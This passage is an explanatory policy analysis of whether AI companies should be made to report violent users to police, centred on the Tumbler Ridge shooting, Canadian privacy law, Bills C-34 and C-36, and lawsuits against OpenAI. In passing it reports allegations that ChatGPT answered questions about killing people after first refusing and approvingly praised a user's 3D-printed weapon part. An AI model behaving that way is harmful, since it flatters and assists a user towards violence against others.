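OpenAI has since said that it would report the same account today, so by its current standards its 2025 threshold for reporting was too high. The company lowered the threshold voluntarily and could raise it again once public attention fades. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that the lack of clear rules in the United States leaves citizens "vulnerable to the whims of providers". A law would also bind every company it covered, whereas someone banned from one chatbot can now move to another whose maker reports less.

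Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child pornography they find on their systems. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, acknowledges these duties in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* but opposes a similar one for AI companies.

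A legal duty to report would have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025 only if its threshold was lower than the company's own "credible and imminent" standard. Even a duty to report people "planning violence", as Eby put it, might not have covered the account, since OpenAI maintains that its staff saw no credible and imminent planning. Supporters therefore need a lower threshold, but most of the objections get stronger as the threshold falls. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thought a reporting rule should be considered but did not want people to see it as "something so easy that was overlooked", according to the Saskatchewan radio station 620 CKRM.

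### Surveillance and candour

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026) distinguishes between regulating a chatbot's answers and making a company monitor its users. He argues that governments can require safer answers without asking anyone to report suspicious behaviour. He also doubts that a reporting duty would remain limited to chatbots. Technology companies handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same standards would presumably apply to almost everything anyone writes.

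Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that OpenAI already scans conversations and could report what its staff find without looking for more. American law similarly requires providers to report child abuse material they actually know about, but does not require them to search for it.

However, if companies must report only the threats they know about, they have an incentive to avoid finding out about them. They could scan fewer conversations, or sell more accounts on the promise that they won't look. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require monitoring, which is what Geist fears. His warning about emails and documents is more speculative, because a law can name the services it covers. Lawmakers would still need a reason to treat a private diary in a cloud folder differently from the same words typed to ChatGPT, and the best one is probably that a chatbot answers and can help with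 a plan.

Michael German, the former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms". But he also thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm. Like Geist's distinction, this position focuses on what the chatbot does. Such liability would give OpenAI a reason to fix the replies Follman reported, but it would not settle what the company should do about a dangerous user whose requests ChatGPT had refused.

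Diab expects people to say less to chatbots, or stop confiding in them, if they believe anything they write could lead to a police report. This could do harm, because someone with violent thoughts but no plan might otherwise calm down while writing about them or accept a suggestion to see a doctor.

ChatGPT still has hundreds of millions of users, although OpenAI has said publicly since August 2025 that it may report those who threaten others. That total doesn't show whether the most troubled users have become more guarded. Tran and colleagues (2025), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that whether chatbot users accept disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent. This suggests that a narrow rule, explained in advance, would reduce trust less than a vague one, though the finding doesn't measure what people in a crisis would do.

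### Missing context and over-reporting

Diab's main objection is that AI companies are badly placed to judge danger. An internet provider that finds an illegal image has evidence of a crime, but an AI company that finds a violent message has to interpret it and predict what its author will do. Health professionals struggle with such predictions even when they know a patient's psychiatric history and access to weapons. The company has only the conversation, and a violent message may come from someone writing a crime novel, playing out a video game scenario or venting frustration.

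Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that a company that lacks context could pass the case to someone who has it. Diab himself notes that police in Tumbler Ridge had much of that context. His point about missing context is still a good reason not to treat a company's report as proof of danger.

He also warns that a legal duty would encourage companies to report whenever they were in doubt. If they could be fined for staying silent but not for reporting needlessly, they would have a reason to send police weak cases as well as strong ones, and police would have to find the missing context. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by punishing only companies that knew of a serious danger and deliberately didn't report it, and by protecting decisions made in good faith.

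But companies already face this pressure without such a law. OpenAI's referrals rose sharply in 2026, while it was defending lawsuits over the shooting. Without a legal duty, the realistic outcome is that each company decides privately how many people to report, with its own liability in mind, and it may report too many as easily as too few.

False alarms about writers and researchers should be among the easier ones to avoid, if a person reads enough of the conversation. A reviewer who can see the surrounding chapters can usually recognize a chapter of a thriller. OpenAI gives a similar reason for human review, saying that software may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". But reviewers can't dismiss every story, because a dangerous person may also ask for one, as prosecutors allege happened in the Massachusetts murder case.

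### A worked example

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users who are planning an attack. Nobody knows that share, so the inputs below are illustrative.

Suppose a company has one billion users in a given year and 1 in 10 million of them, or 100 people, are planning an attack. The company's system reports 90% of them, or 90 people. It also wrongly reports 1 in 100,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Police would receive about 10,090 reports, and fewer than 1% would be correct.

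This system makes the right decision about 99.999% of harmless users, but almost all its reports are still false because harmless users outnumber attackers by about ten million to one. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of wrongful reports.

| Harmless users wrongly reported | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | About 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
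| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |

Catching more attackers barely raises the share of reports that are correct. If the system found all 100 attackers but still wrongly reported 1 in 100,000 harmless users, about 1% of its reports would be correct.

Reporting may still be justified even if few of the people reported are attackers. At the middle rate, police would look into about 112 people for each attacker on the list. Many people would accept 112 calm doorstep conversations to find someone planning a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 112 armed raids. The benefit is also uncertain, because police may visit a real attacker and fail to stop the attack.

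The example can also be used to estimate the burden on police that worries Diab. If 20 million of the billion users lived in Canada, police there would receive about 200 false reports a year at the middle rate, which they could probably manage, and 20,000 at the highest. Whether a legal duty would overwhelm them therefore depends mostly on how many doubtful cases it led companies to report.

### Why human review matters

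Software alone would probably struggle to reach the two lower error rates. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless users, or about a million people, human reviewers reading the conversations would have to dismiss 99% of those flags to reduce false reports to 10,000, and 99.9% to reduce them to 1,000. Most of the system's accuracy would then come from the reviewers.

Human review would also take a lot of people. At ten minutes per case, a million flags would occupy about 90 full-time reviewers for a year, and ten minutes is not long for a conversation that runs over several days. OpenAI described its reviewers in 2025 as a "small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. A law that required human review without requiring enough reviewers might lead to hurried decisions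 or long delays.

Reviewers will also dismiss some real attackers. If they dismissed one in five of the 90 the software found, 18 would go unreported, in addition to the 10 the software missed. A company can dismiss fewer attackers by telling reviewers to report doubtful cases, but then it will report more harmless people.

### What counts as a false alarm

A false alarm may still reach someone who needs help. If a suicidal man writes about shooting his colleagues but was never going to do it, a report about him is a false alarm under the definition used here, but a visit from someone with the right training could still save his life.

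It can also be impossible to tell afterwards which reports were false alarms. If a police visit persuades someone to give up a real plan, the police may have a record of a worried family and no attack, much as they would if the person had only been fantasizing. If officers had gone to Van Rootselaar's home in June 2025 and found no plan, they might well have recorded a false alarm. Counting the attacks or arrests that follow reports therefore leaves out any attacks the reports prevented.

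Critics of mandatory reporting can fairly answer that this argument could justify reporting almost anyone in distress. It also assumes that a police visit helps. When OpenAI disclosed its policy in August 2025, many readers objected that armed police often lack de-escalation training and can make a mental health crisis worse, according to Al-Sibai. She also raised the danger of "swatting", in which someone makes a false threat so that armed police go to another person's home. An impostor could open an account in a victim's name, describe an attack and wait for the company to report it. Reviewers could check the account's history for signs of this, and police could make inquiries before sending armed officers, but both checks take time that an imminent threat may not allow.

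A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. The company said its referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports in support, as Rijo noted. One concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

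The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but if the man would never have acted on what he wrote, he lost almost two months of his freedom over a private conversation. The case shows that referrals can lead to an arrest, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent violence.

The lawyer also complained that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. This complicates the position of privacy advocates who want companies to hand over as little as possible, because a reply might show that the user was playing a game or that the chatbot had led him towards the subject. If a company sends police only a short summary at first, that summary should describe both sides of the conversation fairly.

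### Evidence from other reporting schemes

The American scheme for child abuse material is the closest large precedent. Online companies that learn of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. *Closing the Reporting Gap* suggests the scheme as a possible model for reporting threats of violence.

Under the scheme, OpenAI alone made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is hundreds of times its recent rate of police referrals. Several reports can concern the same user or image, as OpenAI explained in an earlier report on child safety, so the total is not a count of offenders.

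Grossman and colleagues (2024), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that reports in this scheme varied in quality and that police forces had more of them than they could handle. This supports Diab's warning. Reports about violence could easily be worse in quality, because software can match many abuse images against known files but cannot do the same for a threat that someone has just written. But a duty limited to serious cases that a person had already reviewed would produce far fewer reports, so the overload need not recur on the same scale.

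Suicide prevention offers a second comparison. Marks (2019) warned that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary involuntary hospital stays, but this warning does not establish how often these harms occur. It is especially relevant to people who write about both suicide and killing others, because a report about the threat to others may send police to someone in a suicidal crisis.

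Both comparisons are evidence of what can keep a company's report from leading to a useful response, but neither shows whether mandatory reports would prevent attacks, which is the most important question for Tumbler Ridge. The child abuse scheme mostly deals with material that already exists, and the suicide systems look for a different danger.

### Alternatives to mandatory police reports

Lawmakers could combine several of the designs below. The table compares who would receive a warning under each one and what it might have done in June 2025.

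| Design | Who receives the warning | Possible effect in June 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory police reports | Police | A report, if the threshold was lower than OpenAI's | Companies may report too many people |
| Independent screening body | Trained staff outside the company | A second opinion on OpenAI's decision | Still depends on companies scanning private conversations |
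| Threat assessment team | Specialists who gather information from several sources | A chance to connect the chats with her history | Needs time and trained staff |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Someone who knows the user | A warning at home, if she had linked or named a suitable person | That person may be a target or an accomplice |
| Published statistics with audits | An auditor and the public | No immediate warning, but outside scrutiny of the rules | Usually works after the fact |

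Some commentators want companies to send worrying cases to an independent "digital safety commission" with its own threat assessment staff. Diab compares it to the federal agency that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and decides which to pass to law enforcement. He accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting and clarify who is responsible for decisions. But he objects that it would still receive fragments of conversation from people whom companies were constantly monitoring.

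The objection about fragments is weaker if the law lets the commission check what police already know. In June 2025, that check could have linked the flagged messages to Van Rootselaar's police history. The commission would hold private conversations from people who had committed no crime, so it would need strict limits on what it kept and who could see it. It could also become overloaded, as the American scheme for reporting child abuse did despite having NCMEC between the companies and the police.

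A specialist threat assessment team would have options besides calling the police. Its members might speak to a parent about locking up guns, or ask a doctor to see the person. This answers much of the worry about armed police visits, but it is too slow for someone who is about to attack. It also depends on finding people who know the user, and Van Rootselaar had left school years before.

**Parents and trusted contacts.** OpenAI's parental alerts might have helped in this case if they had existed then and covered threats against others. Van Rootselaar was 17 that spring, and a warning might have led her mother, who owned guns, to move them out of the house. But teenagers can avoid linking their accounts, and an alert could also have left the mother to confront Van Rootselaar, who later killed her. Adults choose their own trusted contacts, and if prosecutors are right about James Bryant,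 a contact can know about an attack and say nothing.

Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary agreements with each major AI company, as Solomon did with OpenAI, and bring mental health and police expertise into the companies' procedures. This would avoid a legal incentive to over-report and could start sooner than a new law. But the promises Solomon announced had no deadlines or penalties, and a company that declined to negotiate would have no obligations.

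Geist would start by requiring companies to disclose their safety policies, including their standards for escalating a case beyond a ban, and to publish yearly totals of what they send to governments or police. If the standards proved too strict, governments could then set uniform ones. OpenAI already publishes totals of the emergency requests it receives from authorities, but its transparency page gives no total for the violence referrals it makes on its own initiative. It received ten emergency requests from July to December 2025 and disclosed data in one case, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 28 in the next six months.

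OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of account bans. Even a full count of referrals would not reveal a case like this one, because OpenAI never made the referral. To find such cases, an outside auditor would have to read a sample of accounts that the company had banned for violence without telling police, and judge whether each decision was reasonable given what reviewers knew at the time. To measure false alarms, the auditor would also need police to disclose what they found when they followed up on referrals.

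## Canadian law on AI and online harms before and after the shooting

No Canadian statute required OpenAI to tell the police about Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Federal privacy law allowed the company to report it in some circumstances, at its discretion. Two bills on AI and online harms had lapsed five months earlier, and people sometimes blame that for what happened. Since the shooting, the federal government has introduced a bill under which a new regulator would advise AI companies when to contact the RCMP, but the companies could ignore the advice without penalty.

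### What the law required in June 2025

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is the main federal law on how businesses handle personal information. A business normally needs a person's consent to disclose this information, but section 7(3) lists cases in which it "may" do so without consent. Two of these cases could have applied to a dangerous ChatGPT user.

The emergency disclosure exception, in paragraph (e) of the text published by Justice Canada, covers an emergency that "threatens the life, health or security of an individual". The company may tell anyone who needs the information, so it could contact a parent or a school as well as the police. It must then inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. If OpenAI had used this exception in June 2025, it would have had to write to Van Rootselaar about the report, perhaps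 before officers had reached her home.

Paragraph (d) allows a company to disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. The company does not have to write to the person whose information it discloses. But describing a shooting to a chatbot is not normally a crime, so OpenAI would probably have needed grounds to believe that a real attack was coming soon.

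Both exceptions fit an imminent attack better than one with no date, so a cautious lawyer at OpenAI could have argued against a referral. But the legal risk was small, because the federal privacy commissioner can investigate a complaint and recommend changes but cannot fine a company for an improper disclosure. OpenAI could also have argued that its users had accepted a privacy policy that allowed such reports. The company has attributed its decision to its own threshold for alerting police, not to Canadian privacy law.

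British Columbia's privacy act has a similar exception for compelling circumstances that affect someone's health or safety, and it also requires notice to the person whose information is disclosed. Criminal law added no duty to report. The Criminal Code punishes people who know of planned treason and fail to report it, but it has no such general rule for planned murder.

### The two bills that lapsed in January 2025

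The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. Most of its duties fell on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, check that their precautions worked, keep records and publish a plain description of each system. The original bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

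AIDA made no exception for private conversations, but it regulated AI systems and had no rule on what a company should do about a dangerous user. Its closest provision was a requirement to notify a federal minister if the use of a high-impact system had caused material harm or was likely to. A user planning a shooting with ChatGPT arguably met that description. But the drafters seem to have had faulty or biased systems in mind, and the notice would have gone to the minister instead of the police. OpenAI's leaders did not think the danger was credible and imminent, so they could also have decided that harm was not "likely".

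A company that broke AIDA's main duties would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. A separate offence, with fines of up to $25 million or 5%, would have applied if a company made an AI system available, knowing that its use was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about that risk, and the harm then occurred. This offence might have been more relevant to Tumbler Ridge than the notice rule because it concerned the product itself. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that the use of ChatGPT caused the harm, which is one of the hardest questions in the case.

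The Online Harms Act was the first part of Bill C-63, from February 2024. It would have required large social media services to reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence. They would also have had to block access to child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The maximum fine was $20 million or 8% of global revenue.

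This act would not have covered ChatGPT. It applied to services whose main purpose was to let users communicate with one another by sharing content, whereas ChatGPT users mostly communicate with a machine. It also excluded private messages and did not require services to tell police about a user who seemed to be planning violence.

Both bills lapsed when Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ends a session, and most unfinished government bills lapse with it. *Canada tables Bill C-36*, an article from the legal publisher The Legal 500, correctly notes that the end of C-27 left Canada "without specific and broad-based federal AI regulation". This doesn't show that either bill would have led OpenAI to call the RCMP.

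The timing also counts against the claim. The government had said AIDA would take effect no earlier than 2025. Both acts needed regulations before they could work properly, and the Online Harms Act also needed a new commission. Even if Parliament had passed both in December 2024, they probably would not have been fully working six months later.

The loss of C-27 left a gap in oversight. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, published after the shooting by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University in Montreal, argued that American companies had made safety decisions "with no Canadian regulator empowered to scrutinize them". AIDA, which was part of C-27, would have let federal officials demand records from companies like OpenAI, and a company that expects such a demand may take more care over a difficult case. But neither bill would have created a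 duty to report.

### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

In March 2026 the government reconvened its expert group on online safety, partly to advise on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers. On June 10 it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers chatbots. Blakes, a Canadian law firm, notes that the bill keeps the seven categories of harmful content from the earlier Bill C-63.

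*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a chatbot service partly by whether it can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. ChatGPT almost certainly fits this definition. The bill's duties would apply to chatbots with more users than a threshold the cabinet has yet to set, and to smaller ones that the cabinet considers a significant risk. The bill exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with a chatbot.

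A company that operates a regulated chatbot would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot gives users harmful content, including content that incites violence;
- make the chatbot break off if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages suicide or serious violence;
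- submit a "digital safety plan" to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish most of it.

These duties address much of what Follman reported about the second account. If ChatGPT did answer questions about killing people after first refusing, the Commission could have asked whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. It is less clear that the crisis rule would have applied, because Van Rootselaar may have presented her ideas as fiction or fantasy without stating an intention. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's reported praise for her 3D-printed weapon part would count as encouraging violence if she had not told it what the part was for.

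### The proposed guidelines on telling the RCMP

Section 17 of C-34 comes closest to the rule Premier Eby has asked for. It would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

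That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. It doesn't require an imminent attack or an identified target, and Canadian courts hold that reasonable suspicion requires only a possibility, not a probability. Van Rootselaar's June 2025 messages could well have met it, since some of OpenAI's staff read them as a sign of real violence.

However, the section sets only the outer limit, and the Commission would choose which circumstances within it call for a report. It could include only cases with a target or an approaching date. It would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression, and consult the RCMP and the federal privacy commissioner. If it rejected a recommendation, it would have to explain why to the commissioner. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, nobody can know how many people companies would be expected to report.

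A company that ignored the guidelines would not break the law. The drafters evidently chose this, because the same bill refers to an existing federal law that requires the reporting of online child sexual abuse material. They left the question of a binding duty to a review of the act, which the responsible minister would have to begin within three years of the relevant section taking effect. The review's report would have to recommend whether to require companies to notify the police. If the section took effect in 2027, that recommendation might not arrive until 2031.

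The Commission might be able to act sooner. Section 52 requires chatbot companies to follow any regulations on how to deal with users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the Commission could write those regulations. They could arguably include a requirement to call the police. But a company could reply that Parliament would not have asked for voluntary guidelines and a later review if it had meant the Commission to impose a duty immediately.

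Even voluntary guidelines could have made a difference in June 2025. Employees who wanted to contact the RCMP could have cited an official Canadian standard, and leaders who overruled them would have had to explain why they were not following it. OpenAI would also have known from the guidelines how to reach the force.

C-34 would also make police referrals easier to scrutinize. Each company's safety plan would have to include any criteria it uses for notifying police, the number of notifications it made and the name of every police force it contacted. The company would leave the circumstances of each case out of the published version. Canadians would get some of the figures that OpenAI has so far withheld, though a company with no criteria could apparently report that it had none.

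To find cases that a company decided not to report, the Commission could send inspectors to demand documents and summon witnesses to testify under oath. It could also receive confidential complaints from company employees. But the bill allows complaints only from "a person in Canada", which would exclude an OpenAI reviewer in San Francisco who believed managers were ignoring a threat.

### Bill C-36 and its higher threshold

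The government introduced a separate privacy bill, C-36, five days after C-34. According to Justice Canada, it would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new act. The bill does not revive AIDA.

Section 44 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) allows a company to disclose information to a government institution if the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information relates to an offence, including one about to happen. This is essentially PIPEDA's rule on suspected crime, and is stricter than the threshold in C-34, which requires only grounds to suspect a risk. The Commission's guidelines could therefore recommend a report that section 44 doesn't permit. C-36 also has an emergency exception, but a risk of violence at some unknown date may not be an emergency.

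A binding duty to report would avoid this problem, because C-36 lets companies disclose whatever the law requires. Voluntary guidelines would presumably not count as a legal requirement. Eby had argued that a mandatory standard would protect companies from privacy complaints, and the two bills support that argument.

The penalties also give companies a reason not to report users. According to Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*, C-36 allows administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and fines of up to $25 million or 5% for knowingly breaking certain provisions. People could also sue for damages once the privacy commissioner or a court had found a breach. A company that reported a harmless user without a valid exception might face some of these consequences, while one that ignored C-34's guidelines and failed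 to report a dangerous user would face no penalty under either bill. Regulators would probably be lenient towards a company that honestly tried to prevent a killing, but Parliament could remove the doubt by adding an exception to C-36 for good-faith reports made under the guidelines.

The table compares the laws and bills. Each maximum penalty is the greater of the two amounts.

| Law or bill | When a company can tell police | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Stage in early December 2026 |
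|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | May report an emergency, or an offence it reasonably believes has happened or is about to | Anyone who needs to know in an emergency; a government institution for an offence | No fine for an improper disclosure | In force |
| AIDA (C-27) | No rule on police; must give notice of actual or likely material harm | Federal minister | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | Lapsed in January 2025 |
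| Online Harms Act (C-63) | No rule on users planning violence | None | $20 million or 8% | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| C-34 | Should report in circumstances the Commission chooses, where there are grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | RCMP | None for ignoring the guidelines; $20 million or 5% for offences such as defying an order | House of Commons committee |
| C-36 | May report an offence it reasonably believes has happened or is about to | Government institution | $25 million or 5% | Awaiting second-reading debate in July; no later step known |

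### Where the bills stand

C-34 is the more advanced of the two. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that the House of Commons debated it for several days in October and that by November 5 it was before the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, appeared on December 1. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which changes succeed. The bill would then need to pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate, and it would take effect only when the cabinet ordered it.

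C-36 has moved more slowly. Parliament's page for the bill, Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), showed no debate by July.

Miller mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended C-34 before the committee, but MediaPolicy.ca's account of the hearings is mostly about other parts of the bill. Members have argued about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hatred. The opening remarks published in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) also concentrated on the ban, online hate and how much the bill leaves to regulations. MPs may therefore approve the guidelines on telling the RCMP without examining them closely.

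British Columbia has looked to Ottawa for a reporting rule. Sharma, its attorney general, said the federal bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The province could probably write its own reporting duty, since provincial laws already require people to report suspected child abuse. But if several provinces did so, AI companies could face a different threshold in each, which Eby hoped a national standard would prevent.

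### A narrow duty or a broad safety law

Politicians have most clearly supported a specific duty to report, while most of the Canadian experts who have commented prefer broader regulation or see reporting as only one part of it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned against starting with reports to police. It argued that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections" (rights in Canada's constitution). It also called reporting a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and wanted the law to require risk assessments and safer design instead.

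The objection about timing applies to OpenAI's threshold but not to C-34's, which doesn't require imminence. The Centre's wider argument is more persuasive. A reporting duty would not have changed what ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar, and safer replies might have helped even if nobody had recognized how dangerous she was. But safer design can't replace reporting, because staff would still have to decide what to do about messages like hers.

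C-34 combines the two approaches, with binding duties on design and voluntary guidelines on reporting. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step if the government writes and carries out the regulations well, Global News reported. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants Ottawa to go further on chatbots that flatter users and agree with them. His concern applies to the cheerful approval in Follman's excerpts, which the bill's ban on encouraging violence might not cover.

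Others think the bill is already too broad. The digital rights group OpenMedia called it a mix of overdue measures and serious missteps, and warned in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that it could reach cloud storage, games and message boards. Geist objects that the government has left dozens of important questions to later regulations. That criticism has some merit on reporting, because MPs will vote without knowing which conversations the Commission will want companies to send to the RCMP. But as evidence about false alarms came in, the Commission could revise its guidelines more easily than Parliament could amend a statute.

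The Centre also wanted the government to stop dividing online harms and AI safety between two ministers. The government kept the division, with Miller's department responsible for C-34 and Solomon's for C-36. The two bills' mismatched thresholds suggest the Centre was right to worry about this division.

### Applying Canadian law to an American company

C-34 would apply to any large chatbot that the public can use in Canada, wherever its operator is based. For ordinary violations, the Commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, one penalty could reach $600 million. The Commission could also turn its orders into orders of the Federal Court of Canada.

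Canada could have difficulty collecting a fine from OpenAI, which has no Canadian office and presumably keeps most of its staff, records and assets in the United States. American courts often enforce ordinary judgments from other countries but generally not foreign fines, and California's law on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines. C-34 also gives the Commission no express power to block a chatbot in Canada. The regulator would depend partly on the company's wish to keep its Canadian customers, which is probably strong at OpenAI and weaker at a small foreign company with few of them. The bill would not cover someone who downloaded an AI model and ran it offline, and no company would see those conversations.

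A reporting duty would be easier for an American company to follow than a broad safety law, because the company would only have to send information to the RCMP. It would be harder to enforce, because Canadian officials would rarely learn of a case the company didn't report. It could also conflict with American law if a court decided that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT and bars such disclosures to foreign police. If Canada used voluntary guidelines instead, the company could comply with that ruling without breaking Canadian law.

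A future Canadian government that wanted to fine an American AI company for failing to report a user could also face pressure from the US government. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

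## The lawsuits against OpenAI

Victims' families, survivors and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. Because the company has its headquarters in California, they avoid the difficulty a Canadian regulator could have in collecting a fine from it. They want OpenAI to pay for harm that Van Rootselaar inflicted. As of early December 2026, no ruling is known on whether the law allows that.

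### The cases

Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, survived being shot three times, filed the earliest known suit in Canada on March 9. According to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Edmonds alleged that ChatGPT had provided "information, guidance and assistance" for an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. On April 29, the Vancouver law firm Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott and an American firm, Edelson PC, filed seven suits in California. National Post's *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Gebala's family was withdrawing the Canadian suit.

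| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Court | Main claims | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Cia Edmonds | Canadian court | ChatGPT helped with the attack | Lawyers said in April that the family was withdrawing it |
| April 29 | Seven victims or their families | US District Court, Northern District of California | Negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability, unfair competition | Motions to dismiss pending |
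| September 2 | Thirty people present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal | Same | Similar claims, plus the allegation that Lehane's department overruled the investigators | Motions to dismiss pending |
| September 21 | Province of British Columbia | Same | Negligence in not telling the RCMP; misleading assurances about safety | Motion to dismiss pending |

Energeticcity.ca's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026) names Maya and the father of Abel Mwansa Jr., a 12-year-old who died, among the April plaintiffs. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that the September group brought the total to 37. The province's suit makes 38, but by November OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss 41 suits, so at least three less publicized ones must also have been filed.

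The families and survivors also name Altman as a defendant. The plaintiffs in all seven April suits request jury trials. Most of the September plaintiffs were not shot, so they presumably seek compensation for psychological harm, which courts tend to limit more tightly than compensation for physical injury.

Edelson PC (2026) describes the complaints on its website, but the firm is paid only if its clients win and uses the same page to seek new clients. It says OpenAI allegedly "knew about the shooting eight months in advance", which overstates its own case. According to the firm's fuller summary, the complaints allege that staff found a credible threat of gun violence, which is not the same as knowing about this attack.

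Successful negligence and wrongful death claims lead to damages, while the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law mainly allows a court to order a company to change its practices or return money it took unfairly. People who never paid OpenAI may find that law hard to use.

British Columbia would spend any proceeds on the town, including a new school, Weichel reports. Workers began demolishing the old school over the summer. The province has to prove losses of its own, and American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services. The loss of the school may be easier to claim, though OpenAI could argue that the province chose to tear it down.

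Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman in June. According to Bond, the suit was the first by a US state against the company. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers.

### The failed mediation

The two sides had tried mediation before the September suits. Premier Eby blamed the thirty new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, The Canadian Press reported. He said his government fully supported the plaintiffs and intended to join the litigation if it could do so without hindering the families. A day earlier, Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, had said in a statement published by the Government of British Columbia (2026) that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm.

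OpenAI is not known to have publicly explained why the mediation ended. Its closest known comment came on September 2, when Kwon told Bond that the company had approached the litigation with respect for the families and would "continue to engage in good faith with that process". He was talking about the litigation in general, so his statement neither confirms nor contradicts Eby's account.

Eby had a stake in the dispute because his government was preparing its own suit. Leaving a mediation is not improper in itself, since either side may decide that the other wants too much or offers too little. The two sides' proposals are not public. But OpenAI had a tactical reason to wait, because it was asking the court to send the cases to Canada, where awards are usually lower.

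### Did OpenAI owe a duty to strangers?

Negligence law generally does not require people to act when someone else is in danger. For example, a person who hears an acquaintance threaten murder usually breaks no law by keeping quiet. The main exceptions are for people who helped create the danger or who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. A special relationship can create a duty to warn, which is a legal obligation to act when one knows that a person poses a serious danger to others.

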